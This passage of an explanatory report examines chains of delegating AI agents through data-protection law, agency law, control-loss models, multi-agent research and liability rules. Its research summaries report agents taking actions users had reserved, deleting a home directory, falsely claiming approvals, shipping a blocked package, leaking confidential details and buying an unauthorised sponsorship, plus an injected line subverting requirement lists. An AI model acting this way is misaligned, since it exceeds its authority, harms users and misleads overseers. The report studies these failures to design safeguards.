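The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, explained in *Opinion 22/2024* (2024) how far down the chain the controller must look. A controller can authorise a specific sub-processor for a specific task. If the processor asks for this and hears nothing by the deadline, it must treat the silence as a refusal. Alternatively, the controller can give a general authorisation with a list of approved sub-processors. The processor must then point out any planned change early enough for the controller to object.

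Under either arrangement, however low the risk, the controller should always have the name, address and contact person of every processor in the chain, and a description of what each one does. One reason is that a controller that erases someone's data must normally tell everyone who received it. Another is that if a company in the middle becomes insolvent or stops answering, the controller has to contact the next one directly.

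The EDPB is less strict about checking. The controller must verify that each company can protect the data, but how thoroughly it must check depends partly on the risk. It can start from the information its own processor supplies, and it need not routinely collect every contract between the companies below it. The law firm HSF Kramer still describes the Board's expectations as relatively high.

These duties are the same whether B's company is the firm's agent or a contractor. The firm must know that D's company has the addresses. If the companies hosting B's and D's models process the addresses, they probably belong on the list too, so hiring two AI agents could add four companies to it.

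### What carries over to AI agents

The GDPR's list of recipients is probably the easiest safeguard to adopt. B can add D's company to a list whenever it passes something on, and the firm can require this for drawings and passwords as well as personal data. Treating silence as a refusal also suits software, because B can easily wait for an answer. A general authorisation is riskier, because somebody at the firm has to read the notices in time to object.

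Separate accounts also work well for AI agents. A bank might hesitate to open a new account for every $3,000 job, but a payment provider can create one in software. Comparing records takes equally little effort, so the firm could do it every night. The Madoff case shows that the records need to come from different sources. If A spends the money and also writes the only log, comparing that log with A's summary of it proves very little. The firm should check A's log against bank statements and suppliers' invoices. To check D the same way, the firm needs its contract with B's company to give it a right to see the relevant accounts.

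Fortune (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in the US Senate in July 2026, which would make some of this record-keeping compulsory. The bill generally requires "custodial user agents", defined as agents that act for a user within documented and revocable limits, to keep real-time records of what they do. It also directs the government's standards institute to identify or develop ways to verify a user's delegation. This addresses a weakness in delegation chains, where each company can verify only the part it sees.

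The protections that depend on regulated custodians are much harder to transfer. D's company may be a start-up with little capital and no outside auditor, and nobody will pay for an audit to protect a payment of 32 cents. A depositary can investigate each custodian before appointing it, but A might hire a dozen companies in an hour. A firm could come closer to the depositary's approach by approving a short list of companies in advance and limiting A to that list.

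No general rule requires B's company to replace whatever D's company loses, in the way that article 21(12) requires of a depositary. The firm can ask B's company to promise this in the contract, but the promise is worth only as much as B's company can pay, and it cannot make a leaked drawing secret again.

Laster could at least rely on a central ledger that the banks and brokers already used. A chain of AI agents has no similar record unless someone sets one up before the money moves. If the firm waits until B's company has failed, it may have to write to companies it has never heard of and hope that they reply.

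## Keeping instructions intact and the principal informed

A firm that can trace every dollar may still not know that its order has gone wrong. Instructions passed down the chain from the firm to D, and warnings passed back up, can change or disappear on the way. The law sometimes treats the firm as knowing something even though nobody told it.

### What an agent has to report

Section 8.11 of the American Law Institute's Restatement requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to tell the principal facts that the principal would want to know or that are material to the agent's duties. This includes facts the agent should know as well as those it does know. If B's company is the firm's agent and hears that the printers are fully booked until after the product launch, it has to tell the firm without waiting to be asked. The agent doesn't have to disclose a fact if doing so would violate a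 superior duty to somebody else, such as a promise to keep another client's plans secret. The principal can also adjust the duty, for instance by asking to hear only about delays of more than a week.

If B's company is a contractor, it does not owe the firm this duty, although the contract may require it to report particular things. A has no legal duties, so the firm has to decide who will receive bad news and instruct A to pass it on to them.

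### Knowledge the firm never received

Imputation treats a principal as knowing what its agent knows. Under section 5.03 of the Restatement, it applies to the principal's legal relations with outsiders and covers facts material to the agent's duties. Section 2332, part of the California Civil Code's *Mutual Obligations Of Principals And Third Persons* (2007), treats principal and agent as sharing notice of anything either ought, in good faith and with ordinary care, to tell the other. The agent's silence therefore does not protect the principal. Without such a rule, a firm could avoid being treated as knowing awkward facts by hiring agents who never report them.

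A sub-agent's knowledge can probably count against the principal too, because the Restatement treats a sub-agent as also being the principal's agent. Under section 2351 of the California code, a lawfully appointed sub-agent represents the principal just as the original agent does.

Suppose B's company is the firm's agent and has properly appointed D's company as a sub-agent to negotiate with printers. A printer warns D that the leaf on the box is another company's registered trademark. D does not pass the warning on, the firm sells its product in 5,000 of these boxes, and the trademark owner sues. Ignorance is not a full defence to trademark infringement, but American courts consider whether the infringement was wilful when they decide whether to award the infringer's profits. The owner can now argue that the firm knew about the trademark, because D's knowledge is imputed to the firm even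 though the firm never saw the warning. A court might hesitate to call the firm a deliberate infringer on imputed knowledge alone, but the firm would still have to contest the claim.

The firm has a good answer if D's company was never its agent, as when B's company is a contractor, or when B's company had no authority to appoint D's company and the firm did not ratify the appointment. The Restatement also makes an exception for facts the agent had a duty to keep secret from the principal. Another generally applies when the agent was acting against the principal, for example by hiding the warning to protect a kickback from the printer. A firm that protects itself by not making D's company its agent would also have no right to hear the warning.

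Whether D's company knows something is less clear when only its software has received the message. In *Quoine v B2C2*, the Singapore court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the trading program. That test works for a program with fixed rules, but no programmer at D's company could have known about a warning that arrived months later. Section 5.03 also covers facts that an agent has reason to know, and a court could well decide that a company has reason to know what is in its own inbox. The same argument applies to warnings that reach A, because A's messages are in the firm's account.

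### Williamson's model of control loss

Instructions can become distorted as they pass from one level to the next. Williamson (1967) modelled this for companies in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*. In his model, managers pass on their superiors' intentions imperfectly, so only a share *a* of the work at each level serves the aims of the level above. If *a* is the same at every hand-off, the share of work that serves the original aims after *n* hand-offs is *aⁿ*. When *a* is 0.9, that share is about 0.73 after three hand-offs and 0.53 after six.

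The formula helps explain why companies do not grow forever. If every manager supervises ten people, each new level multiplies the workforce by ten but the useful work by only nine. Two levels give 100 workers who do the useful work of 81. That may still be very profitable, but wages grow faster than useful work, and eventually another level is not worth adding.

A single rule such as "Do not use this supplier" either reaches D or doesn't, so it makes more sense to read *a* as the probability that the rule survives one hand-off than as a share of useful work. D then has a 73 per cent chance of receiving the rule after three hand-offs, assuming that each is equally risky.

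Williamson also kept *a* constant over time. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, let the quality of communication between levels change. Their simulation led them to conjecture that every hierarchy eventually becomes uncontrollable and cannot recover. A firm with a chain of AI agents can shut down its own part of the chain and start again from the original instruction, a remedy few companies have.

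Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, objected that the loss depends on how managers supervise. If workers cannot tell when somebody is checking on them, the number of levels does not limit the size of the firm. It may do so if workers know when the checks will happen, because they can slack off in between.

Calvo and Wellisz's argument works for shirking, but surprise inspections help less with misunderstandings. Suppose the firm allows $1,000 for printing deposits and B tells D that the limit is $2,000. D can follow B's instruction perfectly and still exceed the firm's limit. An inspector who compares D's work only with B's message will find nothing wrong, so the inspector needs the firm's original instruction.

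Suppose a check after each hand-off finds and repairs a share *c* of the errors. If it compares each message with the previous one, the share of the instructions that survives a hand-off rises from *a* to *a* + (1 − *a*)*c*. The losses still multiply, because an error that gets past one check looks like a correct instruction at the next. A check against the original instruction can also repair errors missed earlier, so if a share *p* is intact before a hand-off, the share intact after it is *ap* + (1 − *ap*)*c*.

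The table uses *a* = 0.9 and a check that catches 80 per cent of errors.

| Hand-offs | No check | Check against the previous message | Check against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

The last column never falls below *c* / (1 − *a*(1 − *c*)), or about 0.976, however long the chain becomes. This is the best case, in which the check has a new chance each time to catch an earlier error. If the check always misses the same kinds of error, the last column is no better than the middle one.

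### How AI agents pass instructions down

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven systems in which several language models work together. The latest version of the paper covers 1,642 recorded runs and sorts the failures into 14 types. Disobeying the task specification made up more than a tenth of the failures, and withholding information from another agent made up less than 2 per cent. Other common failures, such as repeating a step or not noticing that the job was finished, can happen without any hand-off, so poor performance by a chain of agents does not necessarily mean that instructions were lost between them.

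Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) reports that a team of agents, in which a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 divided research among helpers running Claude Sonnet 4, beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 per cent on Anthropic's internal test. This team used about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat. In early versions, the lead agent gave its helpers short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One helper investigated the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Anthropic found that each helper needed an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

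*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing Williamson's formula. The researchers gave AI agents 600 office tasks in which the user reserved certain actions for later approval. In one, the agents had to prepare a batch of supplier payments but not issue any. The tasks contained no attacks or trick messages. Xu and colleagues tested single agents, networks of equals, and trees with one to three levels of supervisors, using five models.

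Single agents took a reserved action in at most 1 per cent of tasks. In the trees, the average was 2.7 per cent with one level, 11.7 per cent with two and 19.8 per cent with three. The trees completed 97.1 per cent of tasks, compared with about 86 per cent for the networks of equals.

The loss of the instruction itself did not follow Williamson's formula, although the rise from 2.7 to 19.8 per cent looks like compounding. The published loss rates for the five models average about 15 per cent with one level, 10 per cent with two and 13 per cent with three. In the three-level trees, 71.9 per cent of the losses occurred at the first hand-off, whereas the formula with *a* = 0.9 gives only 37 per cent (0.1 out of a total loss of 0.271).

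Xu and colleagues conclude that deeper trees mainly gave faulty instructions more opportunities to cause harm. The deeper trees also had more workers and made more tool calls, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of depth. For the packaging firm, the results suggest that A's first message to B deserves more attention than the number of links after it.

Testing A alone would not reveal the problem. When GPT-5.6 Sol led a team of copies of itself, the user's restriction often disappeared from the instructions, but the workers took a reserved action in only 1.0 per cent of tasks. When Sol led cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano workers, they did so in 24.9 per cent. The Sol workers had apparently avoided reserved actions even when their instructions omitted the restriction. Such restraint can also fail. Xu and colleagues recount a July 2026 incident in which a user asked a coding agent running Sol to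 clean up one project folder, and a helper deleted most of the user's home directory.

A restriction can also lose its force while remaining in the message. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 1,296 runs with six model configurations. One model call identified a blocker (such as a missing approval), a second wrote the hand-off, and a third chose an action without seeing the full policy. In one example, the hand-off described a missing security approval as a formality that should not delay the work, and the third call then asked to send the document.

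When the hand-off stated the blocker directly, the blocker always survived and no run ended in a forbidden action. When the hand-off left the next agent to sort out the approval, the blocker did not survive in 76.7 per cent of runs, and 60.8 per cent ended in a forbidden action. The 60.8 per cent figure may be too high for ordinary use, because Sun and colleagues had set up the last agent to treat caveats as no obstacle. But the absence of forbidden actions under the direct wording is encouraging, since it suggests that careful wording can keep a restriction intact through a hand-off.

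Sun and colleagues also repaired 64 damaged hand-offs by restoring four details: that the action must stop, what is missing, who can supply it, and what to do in the meantime. The share of runs ending in a forbidden action fell from 85.2 per cent to zero. Omitting only the explicit instruction to stop raised the share to 7.0 per cent, but omitting any one of the other details kept it at zero. A could therefore write to B, "Do not send the artwork to a printer until the marketing manager approves it. Until then, request quotes using the dimensions only."

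In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), an orchestrator that delegated coding to helpers lost a required detail in 29 of 292 builds (9.9 per cent). In one case, it had the name of a data field but never passed it on, so the helper guessed "content", "data" and "b64" when the right name was "file_data". On compliance tasks, the affected builds scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the rest. The true rate of loss may be higher, because a detail that arrived after the helper had written the code was counted as the helper's mistake.

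Delegation can also fail because the first agent knows too little to ask the right question. Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, found that delegating searches did not consistently improve accuracy. On events too recent for the first agent's training data, delegation could make answers much worse, while the same model did much better when it used the search tool directly. One recurring cause was that the first agent sent its helpers distorted questions.

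Williamson's formula probably works better when each agent changes the work itself. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested models on relays of 20 delegated edits to a document and found that longer relays did more damage. If B and D both edit the artwork file, the firm should compare the final version with its own original, because each edit can add errors to those already in the file.

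### Reports on the way up

The trademark warning had to travel in the other direction, and AI agents lose facts there too. In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) compared how a single agent, a three-stage pipeline, and an orchestrator with specialised helpers checked a bank's new customers for hidden owners, sanctions and similar risks. In tasks where a fact had to cross two hand-offs, they counted how often an agent found the fact but left it out of the reports.

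| Model | Single agent | Pipeline | Orchestrator with helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 16 facts lost | 9 of 16 (56%) | 22 of 26 (85%) |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0 of 27 | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

The stronger model did far better, though its figures of 3 and 6 per cent each reflect a single lost fact. With the weaker model, the orchestrator's team found more of the important facts than the single agent did, but then lost most of them. Because of these losses, the team sometimes failed to investigate a hidden owner, and at other times reported an innocent customer because a helper had left out the details that cleared them. Only 8 of the 596 runs in the main experiment handled the whole case correctly, so the study is better evidence about lost facts than about how well either model would do the job.

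A further problem in chains that cross company boundaries is that the agents cannot see each other's files. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) records more than 2,500 runs in which AI agents acted for different people or organisations. The models included Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. When agents delegated tasks, they frequently dropped, narrowed or broadened limits such as price ceilings and approval requirements. An agent in a contract negotiation reported "Approved and filed" when its lead could find no record of any approval. Others said that nobody had provided a document, although another agent had it and they had never asked for it.

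Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case in which an agent went back to the source to check another agent's factual claim. If D wrongly reports that a printer has accepted the artwork, B may repeat this to A and A to the firm. All three reports would then rest on D's claim, which nobody had checked.

A good final result can hide these failures. In one settlement, both sides filed the same $24,000 figure and passed all ten outcome checks, but the vendor's agent had disclosed confidential information about the cause of the dispute. Shekkizhar and colleagues relied partly on automated tagging and did not estimate how common each failure is, but their results show that current models make these mistakes.

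### The zone of indifference

Tomašev and colleagues borrow a term from management theory, the "zone of indifference", for the range of instructions that someone carries out without thinking critically about them. An office worker will usually book a meeting room without asking why, but will object to forging a signature. In current AI systems, safety training and system instructions set the zone's boundary. A wide zone saves time because a purchasing agent, for example, can handle requests for quotes without debating each one.

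A wide zone also lets small misreadings through. Suppose the firm tells A to keep the product's name secret until launch. A tells B that the name is "confidential for now", and B tells D to "check before publishing the name". D then sends artwork showing the name to six printers. None of these messages would trigger a safety filter, and D has not published anything.

Tomašev and colleagues want AI agents to have "dynamic cognitive friction", meaning they should recognise when a permitted request is too ambiguous in context, then challenge the sender or ask a human. They suspect that agents trained to follow instructions and please people will be less likely to do this.

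An agent that checks for problems also needs the power to stop the work when it finds one. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' tests, a security agent marked a malicious software package "BLOCK", but the agent in charge of the release shipped it anyway. In the packaging example, the firm could make one agent responsible for checking artwork, and could configure the firm's own payment account to reject any printing order that agent hasn't approved.

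Adding friction can take little effort. When Sun and colleagues told the last agent to check for authorisation, the rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2 to 1.6 per cent. But the hand-offs were as misleading as before, so another agent that received one without the extra instruction could still take a forbidden action.

### Checking against the original request

Xu and colleagues compared two ways of enforcing a user's restrictions throughout a chain. In the first, a separate AI agent turned the original request into a set of rules, and software checked every pending action against them. With this method, agents took fewer reserved actions in every model configuration, but the share of tasks completed fell by an average of 1.6 percentage points. The tests automatically approved all requests for confirmation, so a system with an attentive human might do better.

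In the second, each agent passed on an attenuated set of permissions. This stopped every reserved action, but it also blocked up to 54.5 per cent of the steps the task required and reduced completion by up to 36.3 points. Supervisors narrowed the permissions too far because they could not foresee what the workers would need. Attenuation prevents D from gaining powers, but in practice it can also leave D without powers it needs.

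The firm can run the first kind of check on A and its copies, but it does not control B's or D's computers. For those agents, it can require A to quote the relevant restrictions word for word and require B's company to pass the quotation on. It should not send the whole instruction, which may contain prices or plans that D has no reason to see.

A digital signature can prove that nobody altered the quotation on the way. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had an orchestrator extract each requirement as an exact quote plus a rule that software could check, and then signed the list (*Signed but Not Safe*). In their main experiment, with the small model Qwen3-8B, signed lists reduced unsafe decisions under attack from 69.4 to 9.0 per cent. The checking software caught 78.7 per cent of the decisions that broke a requirement, while a language model doing the same job caught 59.0 per cent.

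Most of the remaining risk arose before the signature. When Chen and colleagues inserted one misleading line before the orchestrator made its list, unsafe decisions rose from 16.7 to 97.2 per cent with another small model, gemma-4-12b, and the signature then protected the wrong requirements. Like Xu and colleagues' finding about the first hand-off, this suggests that a person at the firm should read A's list of requirements before A hires anyone. Chen and colleagues also tested an automatic check at this point. It blocked all the inserted attacks but refused 11.1 to 45.8 per cent of ordinary requests, depending on the model, so a firm would need someone available to handle the refusals.

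### What a log has to record

To find out where an instruction changed or a warning stopped, the firm needs the messages themselves. The record of actors in an access token shows who took part, and a list of sub-processors shows who received personal data, but neither contains what the agents told each other. For the printer's warning, a useful entry might look like this:

| What to record | Example |
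|---|---|
| Sender, recipient and the company behind each | The printer to D, which D's company runs |
| Time | 3 March, 14:05 |
| Exact words | The printer's full message about the leaf |
| Instruction in force | B's request for two quotes by Friday, with a reference to the firm's order |
| Authority relied on | B's company's appointment of D's company |
| Action and reason | Requested a quote anyway; treated the trademark as outside its task |
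| People or agents informed | None |

The last two rows are the easiest to overlook. Without them, the firm could see that D received the warning but not why it went no further. A stated reason is useful evidence, although a language model's explanation may not reflect what caused its decision.

The system in which the agents work should write the log, because an agent's own report may be wrong. In Li and Wang's tests, the environment recorded every tool call and which component made it, so they could replay a run and judge each action by the facts at the time. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) proposes writing the entry when the system decides whether to allow an important action, before the action happens. The entry would include the decision, the reason for it, and digital fingerprints of the action, the agent's authority and the evidence. A fingerprint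 can show that a document has not changed since the entry was written, but somebody still has to keep the document.

A complete log can create a legal risk if nobody reads it. Once the printer's warning is in a log the firm can open, the trademark owner has a better argument that the firm had reason to know about it. Nobody can read every entry from a busy chain, so the firm should choose a few events that trigger an immediate message to a named person. A legal warning should be one of these events, and the contract with B's company should require D's company to send it directly to the firm as well as to B.

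## Deciding who answers for a loss

Suppose the printer delivers the firm's 5,000 boxes and none of them will close, because D put a fold line in the wrong place. A reprint costs $6,000. The log shows that D made the mistake, but the firm has never dealt with D's company, and B's company may reply that somebody else was at fault. Whether the firm has to accept that reply depends largely on how each company came into the chain.

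### Sub-agents and substitute agents

An agent that appoints a sub-agent is responsible for the sub-agent's conduct, so the principal can claim from the agent it chose, and that agent can then claim from the sub-agent. An agent that instead finds the principal a substitute agent is responsible only for choosing carefully. If it did so and the substitute makes a mistake, the principal has to claim from the substitute.

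Suppose the car owner's friend gives the brake job to his cousin, who ruins a wheel. If the cousin was the friend's sub-agent, the friend must pay the owner for the wheel, even if the cousin had a good reputation. If the owner had instead asked her friend to find someone to work for her directly, the friend owes nothing unless he chose carelessly, for example by choosing the cousin despite knowing that the cousin had already ruined two other cars.

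The distinction between a sub-agent and a substitute agent matters most when the person who made the mistake has no money. The friend bears that risk if the cousin is a sub-agent, but the owner bears it if the cousin is a substitute agent, so after a loss they each have a reason to disagree about which he was.

### The burned goods in *Calico Printers*

English courts presume that a principal has no contract with a sub-agent. The usual authority is *Calico Printers Association v Barclays Bank Limited*, a dispute about goods shipped to Beirut. According to the summary in Lloyd's Law Reports (1931), the seller gave Barclays the documents that controlled the goods. Barclays was to use a foreign bank nominated by the seller to release the documents when the buyers paid. The seller also asked Barclays to do its best to warehouse the goods and insure them against fire. Barclays told the foreign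 bank to do both if the buyers refused to pay. The goods burned before anyone had paid for or insured them.

The seller sued both banks and lost. Mr Justice Wright found that the foreign bank had been negligent because it neither insured the goods nor told Barclays about the situation, but the claim against it failed because the seller had no privity with it. The seller's contract with Barclays put the collection, storage and insurance entirely at the customer's risk, so that claim failed too.

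Wright held that a principal does not make a contract with a sub-agent merely by expecting the sub-agent to do part of the work. The principal must also have authorised the agent to create that contract, which Wright called "a very different matter requiring precise proof". Even nominating the foreign bank was not sufficient proof.

The packaging firm could face the same problem. If B's terms exclude liability for subcontractors and the firm has no contract with D's company, the firm may have to pay for the reprint even though everyone agrees that D was at fault. The firm could set A to reject any terms with such an exclusion, or at least to show them to a person before accepting.

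### The fake portrait in *Fairlight v Sotheby's*

Sometimes the principal wants to avoid a direct contract. In 2010 Fairlight, an art investor's company, and the dealer Mark Weiss Limited jointly bought a portrait thought to be by the Dutch painter Frans Hals. In 2011 the dealer signed an agreement for Sotheby's to sell it, and the owners received $10.75 million. Tests in 2016 found pigments that nobody used before the twentieth century. Sotheby's refunded the buyer and asked both owners for the money.

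The dealer settled for $4.2 million, but Fairlight refused to pay. It argued that Sotheby's was the dealer's sub-agent, so under *Calico* only the dealer had a contract with Sotheby's. The agreement did not mention Fairlight.

The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in *Sotheby's v Mark Weiss Limited* (Carr, 2020). In May 2011 Fairlight's owner had emailed the dealer permission to sell for at least $12 million, but had asked to be consulted before the dealer consigned the painting to anyone. Fairlight argued that this email was a general appointment, under which the dealer later delegated the sale to Sotheby's. Carr thought this artificial, because in June the painting's two owners had discussed Sotheby's offer, at a lower price, and both had accepted it. The dealer had therefore signed for both owners, though the document named only one of them.

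Carr added that the result would have been the same even if the sub-agency cases had applied. The dealer owned half the painting, so it was more than Fairlight's agent. Sotheby's had also put its own money at risk by guaranteeing authenticity. Fairlight now accepted that it was a party to the contract with the buyer, which neither owner had signed, but denied that it was a party to the contract with Sotheby's. After adjustments between the owners, Fairlight owed $5.375 million plus interest.

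In *Calico* the seller had left the arrangements with the foreign bank to Barclays, whereas Fairlight had agreed to a particular sale through a particular auction house. A firm using AI agents could do either. If B's company asks whether it may use subcontractors and the firm says yes, the firm has permitted delegation but probably has no contract with D's company. If A shows the firm's manager an offer from D's company, with its price and terms, and she accepts it for the firm, the firm probably has a contract with D's company. It can then sue D's company for the reprint, but D's company can also sue the firm for its fee.

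### Suing a sub-agent for negligence

A principal who has no contract with the sub-agent may still be able to sue it in negligence. The House of Lords allowed this in *Henderson v Merrett Syndicates* (1994), which arose from losses at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. Individuals called Names backed insurance policies there with unlimited personal liability. Each Name had a members' agent, who placed them in groups called syndicates. If another company managed the syndicate, the members' agent appointed that company, the managing agent, as its sub-agent to write the insurance.

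The Names alleged that the managing agents had been careless. The court held that if this was true, the members' agents would be responsible, because their promise to underwrite insurance for the Names included a promise that whoever did the work would use reasonable care and skill. The managing agents also owed the Names a duty of care, even though they had no contract with them, because they had taken on responsibility for the Names' affairs. A Name could therefore sue either. This choice mattered in practice because the time limits for claims in contract and negligence can expire on different dates.

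Lord Goff warned against applying this to every chain. He suspected the Lloyd's arrangements were very unusual, and that in many other chains a direct claim would bypass a structure the parties had chosen. In an ordinary building project, for example, an owner unhappy with a subcontractor's work has to claim from the main contractor. A claimant also cannot use a negligence claim to escape an exclusion of liability it has agreed to.

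On this reasoning, the firm would have a fair case against D's company if D's company had taken over the firm's dealings with printers and known whose money it was spending. If D's company merely sold B's company a drawing for $1,000, it looks much more like the builder's subcontractor.

### Two rules for collecting cheques

American banks have worked under both allocations. A cheque from another state often passed through a chain of banks for collection, and the depositor had usually chosen only the first. *Comment on Recent Decisions*, a law-review note on a 1926 Supreme Court case, describes how states disagreed over who was responsible for the other banks.

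Under the New York rule, the first bank guaranteed the collection, and the depositor had no claim against any later bank. Minnesota, Pennsylvania and several other states followed this rule. Under the Massachusetts rule, the first bank was responsible only for taking care in selecting the next bank, which became the depositor's agent and could be sued directly. Illinois, Missouri and Tennessee were among the states that followed the Massachusetts rule.

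Suppose a depositor's bank uses a second bank to collect $1,000, and the second bank fails before passing the money on. Under the New York rule, the first bank owes the depositor $1,000 and has to pursue the failed bank. Under the Massachusetts rule, the depositor has to pursue the failed bank, unless the first bank was careless in choosing it.

*City of Douglas v. Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas* (1926) shows how the New York rule disadvantages depositors. The city's bank sent a cheque to the reserve bank, which forwarded it to the bank that had to pay it. That bank paid with its own cheque on another bank, and both banks then failed. The city sued the reserve bank, but the Supreme Court held that the city's bank had become the owner of the cheque, so the city had no claim against the banks that handled it afterwards.

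The note's author thought the Massachusetts rule more sensible, and it largely prevailed. Section 4-202 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that states enact with small variations, requires a bank to use ordinary care in sending a cheque onwards and to report any loss or delay it discovers. A bank that uses ordinary care in sending the cheque is not liable for another bank's insolvency, neglect or mistake, according to the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 4-202*. Under the official commentary, in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, the bank must also use ordinary care in choosing the next bank. New York has adopted the same limit on liability, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 4-202*, so the New York rule no longer governs these collections there.

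Either rule can work because each gives the depositor somebody to sue, and everyone knows in advance who that is. The seller in *Calico* had neither a contract with the later bank nor a usable claim against the first. The Massachusetts rule suits banks particularly well because a depositor can identify the later banks and regulators supervise them. It would suit the packaging firm less well, since D's company may be a start-up the firm has never heard of. The New York rule is probably the better default for the firm, because B's company chose D and is easier to find.

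### Liability to outsiders

A mistake can also harm someone outside the chain. Suppose D reserves a printing press for the firm and then cancels too late, so the printer loses a day's work. Under section 2351 of the California Civil Code, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 2351*, a lawfully appointed sub-agent represents the principal, and the original agent is not responsible to outsiders for the sub-agent's acts. If D's company was such a sub-agent, the printer would have to claim from the firm or D's company, not from B's company.

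The section covers only claims by outsiders, so B's company may still have to reimburse the firm for whatever it pays the printer. The section also covers only lawful appointments. After an unauthorised hire, the printer would naturally claim from B's company, as the principal of D's company.

### The missing person in the middle

All these rules assume that whoever appoints an agent can pay for the consequences. In the packaging example, A chose B, but A owns nothing and the firm cannot usefully sue itself. A human purchasing agent would at least have owed the firm a duty to choose carefully, and the firm lost any claim for breach of that duty when it replaced the person with software.

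The gap is smaller at the next link, because the company that runs B can answer for bringing in D. It reappears if the firm cannot identify that company, or if the company has no money. The deployer, the company running the downstream agent, or the developer could fill the gap.

#### The deployer

If somebody outside the chain suffers the loss, the deployer is the obvious person to pay. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, describe two grounds on which American courts could hold the deployer liable for its own carelessness: negligent selection, which is failing to take reasonable care in choosing an agent, and negligent supervision, which is failing to monitor or control one. They think the deployer's choice of its own AI agent falls under selection, while that agent's hires are more likely to fall under supervision.

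The reasonable level of supervision depends on the risk. Gabison and Xian contrast an AI agent that books a holiday with one that draws up plans for a public library, selects the materials and orders them. By that standard, a firm could let A buy a $20 stock photograph without supervision but should probably have a person check the artwork before 5,000 boxes are printed.

The objection is that the deployer may be unable to foresee a problem, because it usually cannot inspect the models behind B and D. Gabison and Xian add that if a system is opaque enough, a court may infer carelessness from the harm itself, which would make the deployer liable almost automatically.

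Liability for negligent selection and supervision also does not compensate a deployer that is itself the victim. If the firm pays for the reprint because it supervised A badly, it still bears the loss. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a *New York Times* report of a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

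#### The company running the downstream agent

The company that runs D could have tested D's designs, and it was paid for this one. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes placing responsibility on whoever is best able to prevent, monitor or control the risk. A company providing an AI agent would answer for acts outside the agent's permissions, unsafe automation under its control and failure to keep required logs. The account holder would answer for acts such as giving fraudulent instructions or knowingly overriding a required warning. A misplaced fold line does not fit neatly on either list, because D did what it was asked to do but did it badly, so the contract would have to cover ordinary mistakes.

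Gabison and Xian point out that holding only the orchestrator's company liable also has a drawback, because it gives nobody a reason to improve the agents lower in the chain. If B's company always paid for D's mistakes and never recovered the money, D's company could let D keep making them.

The downstream company's fault may be hard to prove. The fold line might be wrong because A sent the wrong dimensions, because B summarised them badly or because D misread them. When courts cannot separate the causes, they may impose joint and several liability, which lets the victim recover the full amount from any one of those responsible. This protects the victim well, but a solvent company that made a small mistake could have to pay for a bankrupt company's serious one. *Delegation Rights* suggests that providers of high-risk agents might have to carry insurance or post a bond, which would at least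 reduce the number of providers that cannot pay.

#### The developer

Many scholars would treat a failure of an AI system as a product defect and hold its provider liable without proof of carelessness (strict liability). The reason, as Gabison and Xian explain, is that a user may be unable to detect or fix a fault, while the provider can do both. They also note that the law treats some software as a service, and service providers are usually liable only if they failed to take reasonable care. Courts could still apply strict liability to chains of AI agents if they came to see using such chains as an especially risky activity.

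Developers reply that they cannot foresee how customers will use their products. Yao cites the worry that unpredictable liability would discourage innovation or drive developers to jurisdictions with lighter rules. The objection has some force when a company three steps removed from the developer uses a general-purpose model to design packaging, but it is weaker when the developer sells a packaging agent and advertises it as ready for print.

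Strict liability would probably not help the firm with the reprint. American courts generally do not allow product-liability claims for purely financial loss, which they leave to contract law. The proposal makes more sense for people injured by a faulty product, since they had no chance to negotiate terms with anyone in the chain.

Yao would use the record of the interaction to find the point where the AI agent left the task its user had authorised. If the agent did so without checking with the user, responsibility would shift towards the developer. In the Davos case, the user had authorised the agent to arrange meetings but not to buy a sponsorship. This method works well for one user and one AI agent with a complete log. In the packaging example, the firm has only A's log, and B's and D's companies have the others.

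### What California's AB 316 settles

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. They may still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that somebody else was partly at fault.

Srinivasan objects on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog that the statute assumes a single AI system and does not specify which company loses the defence when several companies' agents interact. The wording seems broad enough to deny the defence to all of them, since each developed, modified or used AI. Even then, the court would still have to divide the $6,000 among A's, B's and D's companies.

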